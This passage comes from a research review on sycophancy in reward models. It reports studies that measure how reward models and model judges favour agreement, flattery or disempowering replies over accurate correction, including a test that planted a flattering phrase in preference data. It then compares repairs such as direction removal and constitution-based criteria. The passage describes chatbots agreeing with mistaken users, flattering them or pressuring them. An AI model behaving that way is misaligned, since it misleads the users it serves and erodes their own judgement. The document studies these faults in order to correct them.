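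Counting raters' choices can mislead too. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth, which is dangerous as well as wrong, beats it 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. But a reward model that fits these choices gives agreement a slightly lower average score than correction, because the Bradley-Terry formula puts the dangerous reply 4.6 points below the correction and the others only 0.4 points above it. The margins in the Meta audit therefore can't show by themselves whether a reward model will favor agreement or correction.

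To measure directly whether reward models favor agreement over accuracy, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user stated a false belief, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise. For each question, a language model wrote 64 replies under instructions to support the user's answer and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the replies. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The larger reward models did no better than the smallest.

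The team then checked whether these gaps predict behaviour, using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N replies and a program keeps the one with the highest score. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. So the same reward model can make a chatbot more sycophantic on some questions and less on others, which an average over all questions would not show.

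But the two sets of replies differed in more than agreement. One sample reply begins "Yes, you're basically right", while its counterpart begins "Actually, the correct answer is No." Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have favoured an "encouraging" style, and they did not control for length or sentiment. The gap in reward between the two sets could therefore be partly due to warmth. Comparing replies matched for warmth would separate its effect from that of agreement.

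In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions that each model answered correctly when the user offered no opinion. They then added a suggestion from the user, which was sometimes correct, and recorded how often the reward model gave the suggested answer its highest score.

| Reward model | Agreed when the user was wrong | Agreed when the user was right |
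|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

The difference between the columns shows how well a reward model separates deserved from undeserved agreement. It is 72 points for Skywork-Qwen-8B, while DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, agreed about equally often whether the user was right or wrong. DeBERTa had answered all of these questions correctly without help, but it chose the right answer only 60% of the time after a user suggested that answer. Some of its errors may therefore come from the addition of any extra sentence, not from favoring agreement.

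### Flattery and human judgement

If people prefer flattering replies, a reward model that scores them higher has learned its task correctly, even if the result is unwelcome. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore compared models with people on the same pairs of replies. They generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" GPT-4o rewrote a reply to each question to make it more flattering, then rewrote that version to make it neutral. They paired these two versions so that any other improvement from rewriting would not be limited to the flattering reply. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

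People chose the flattering reply about half the time, while three commercial language models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Developers who replace human raters with such judges may therefore reward more flattery than people want.

Four trained reward models chose flattery slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs. Random choices would disagree half the time, so the reward models predicted people's reactions to flattery only a little better than chance. Matching the overall rate is not enough if a model can't predict when people will welcome praise.

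Bharadwaj and colleagues group agreement, enthusiasm and praise together as sycophancy, so their test can't show which of them the judges liked. In their sample reply about exercise, for example, the flattering version tells users that they are "absolutely right to ask", calls the benefits amazing and praises the "insightful question".

### The preference model trained for Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested whether a preference model, Anthropic's term for a reward model, favours disempowerment potential, as users' thumbs-up ratings do. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invites a disempowering reply, for example by asking Claude to confirm a claim or make a decision. They kept the 360 most likely to elicit such a reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus judged whether each reply was disempowering.

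A preference model about the size of Sonnet, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, then picked the best of up to 32 replies. Picking from more replies did not change the share of disempowering ones much. The team also ran the selection with two artificial preference models, one that always picked a disempowering reply where it could and one that always avoided them. These runs showed how far selection could have moved the share in either direction.

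Training on this preference model would probably not teach Claude to disempower people, but it would not correct the habit either. The average near zero could also result from a preference for disempowering replies on some prompts and against them on others, as in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues. Opus also sometimes classified replies inconsistently for no apparent reason, and random errors like these tend to hide a real preference.

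A reply can also be disempowering without pressuring the user. If a user asks Claude to settle a moral question, a direct answer counts as disempowering even if it is calm and gives reasons. A reply that makes the user feel guilty might count too, but the result doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of reply.

### Repairing the reward

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to repair their reward models with extra training examples. They took pairs of replies in which neither had a given fault, had GPT-4o add the fault to the rejected reply, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the other one. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vague replies and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

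The team attributes the rise of about four points to overcorrection, because the reward models had already chosen flattery less often than people did. With only 100 pairs, the rise could also be chance. The new examples may also have been poor training data, because the rejected reply was already the worse one before GPT-4o added the flattery. A reward model could therefore rank the pair correctly without detecting the flattery.

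Fein and colleagues changed the reward model's internal activity instead of its training. They averaged this activity over replies with a feature, such as hedging, and subtracted the average over replies without it. The result is a direction, p, that represents the feature. They then removed that direction from the activity h produced by any new reply, before the model computed its score:

new h = h − (p · h) p

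Here p · h measures how strongly the feature is present. The method worked well on simple features such as hedging. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and removing the hedging direction made that drop smaller in all five models.

It did not work for sycophancy, where Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. The sore-throat example suggests why. When the doctor has prescribed the antibiotics, "You're right to take them" is the correct reply, and a model that can no longer detect agreement has lost some of the information it needs to recognize that.

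Even where the method works, the right strength depends on the model. The team also measured how well the confidence statements that a reward model favoured matched whether the answers were correct. Removing confidence-related directions at full strength raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. At half strength, the Llama model's correlation stayed at 0.35.

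A reward model can also learn from the start to ignore a feature. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, trained one to maximise:

I(choice; replies) − λ × I(choice; feature)

Here, I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another, and λ sets the weight of the second part. In practice, a small classifier predicts which reply has the unwanted feature from the reward model's internal activity, and training penalises the reward model when the prediction is correct. Unlike removing a single direction, this method can handle complicated relationships.

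To test the method on sycophancy, Li and colleagues planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in a preference dataset. In the most contaminated version, 80% of the pairs contained the phrase, and in 70% of those it was in the chosen reply. An ordinary reward model picked the better reply in a test set 86.4% of the time, but only 79.7% of the time when the phrase was added to the rejected replies. The repaired model's accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 86.2%.

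This was an easier problem than real sycophancy. Li and colleagues inserted the phrase whether or not the user was right, so a reward model could ignore it without losing accuracy. They also used the same phrase in training and testing, so it is unclear whether the repair would work on "Good instinct!" or on a reply that accepts a false premise without comment.

To make the reward readable, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude into 329 separate criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scores a reply on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The team first estimated the weights from the rankings that three open models, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS, gave to sample replies under the constitution's guidance. Gemma's weight on sycophancy was positive, although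 the constitution discourages it. This would have been hard to see in an ordinary reward model, but here the team could change the weight directly.

The grader checks for sycophancy by comparing the reply with new replies to the same prompt without the user's opinion, to see whether the substance has changed. It needs this comparison because agreement in a single reply may be sincere. The method resembles the matched test, except that it varies the prompt instead of the reply.

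Gaebler and colleagues then trained the three models with increasing penalties on sycophancy. They asked each model to rate a text from 1 to 5 after the user said they liked it, and again after the user said they disliked it. The penalty substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three models, though it did not close it. The gap also narrowed for arguments, although the models had trained only on poems and mathematical solutions. A version that barred negative weights on desirable behaviours and positive weights on undesirable ones gave similar results. This restriction would have ruled out Gemma's reward for sycophancy without anyone having to notice it first.

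Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower penalty, which takes a fixed amount off the reward whenever a reply agrees with a mistaken user. The smallest amount that stops training from increasing agreement is:

λ = (1/β) × ln(average of exp(β × reward) over agreeing replies ÷ the same average over correcting replies)

If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. In the earlier example with β at 0.5, the penalty is 0.40 points, which would keep agreement at 50% of the output rather than let it rise to 55%. They proved that this correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but did not train a model with it.

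The repairs also differ in what they demand of developers:

| Repair | What it requires | Known cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adding faults to rejected replies (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Rewritten examples and further training | No loss in general quality, but no gain on flattery |
| Removing a direction (Fein and colleagues) | A small labelled set and no retraining | Average accuracy on a general test fell from 70.1% to 69.3% when removing length bias; sycophancy resisted repair |
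| Hiding a feature during training (Li and colleagues) | A label for the feature on every training pair | Treating length bias at the same time cut accuracy on the planted phrase from 88.6% to 84.4% in one setting |
| Named criteria (Gaebler and colleagues) | A model to grade each reply on 89 criteria, plus new replies for comparison | Some trained models did worse on general tests; behaviour outside the criteria stays uncontrolled |
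| Penalty on agreement (Shapira and colleagues) | A reliable detector of agreement and knowledge of which users are wrong | Untested in training; a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes |

The named criteria are the most expensive of these to run, but they come closest to what the matched test requires because they can weight comfort and agreement separately. The constitution-based set already scores overly harsh feedback separately from overly soft feedback.

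### Pressure without flattery

These experiments varied agreement, praise and formality, but not guilt, urgency or claimed closeness, so sycophancy tests don't show whether reward models can tell support from persuasive pressure. In the sore-throat example, "Ignore this and you'll let your family down" comes with correct advice that contradicts the user, so it would pass a sycophancy test. A penalty on agreement wouldn't change its score either. Because the penalty would make agreeing replies rarer, all corrections, including those that pressure the user, would make up a larger share of the output.

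Developers could add criteria for pressure to a reward like the one Gaebler and colleagues built, perhaps starting from the eight cues in Google DeepMind's study of manipulation. The grader would have to distinguish honest warnings from scare tactics, since "Ring your doctor today" can be pressure or sound advice, depending on the case. It might also help to compare replies to two versions of the prompt, one in which the user accepts the chatbot's advice and one in which the user resists it. If the chatbot expresses concern in both, the concern is probably support, but if it mentions the user's family only when the user resists, it is probably applying pressure.
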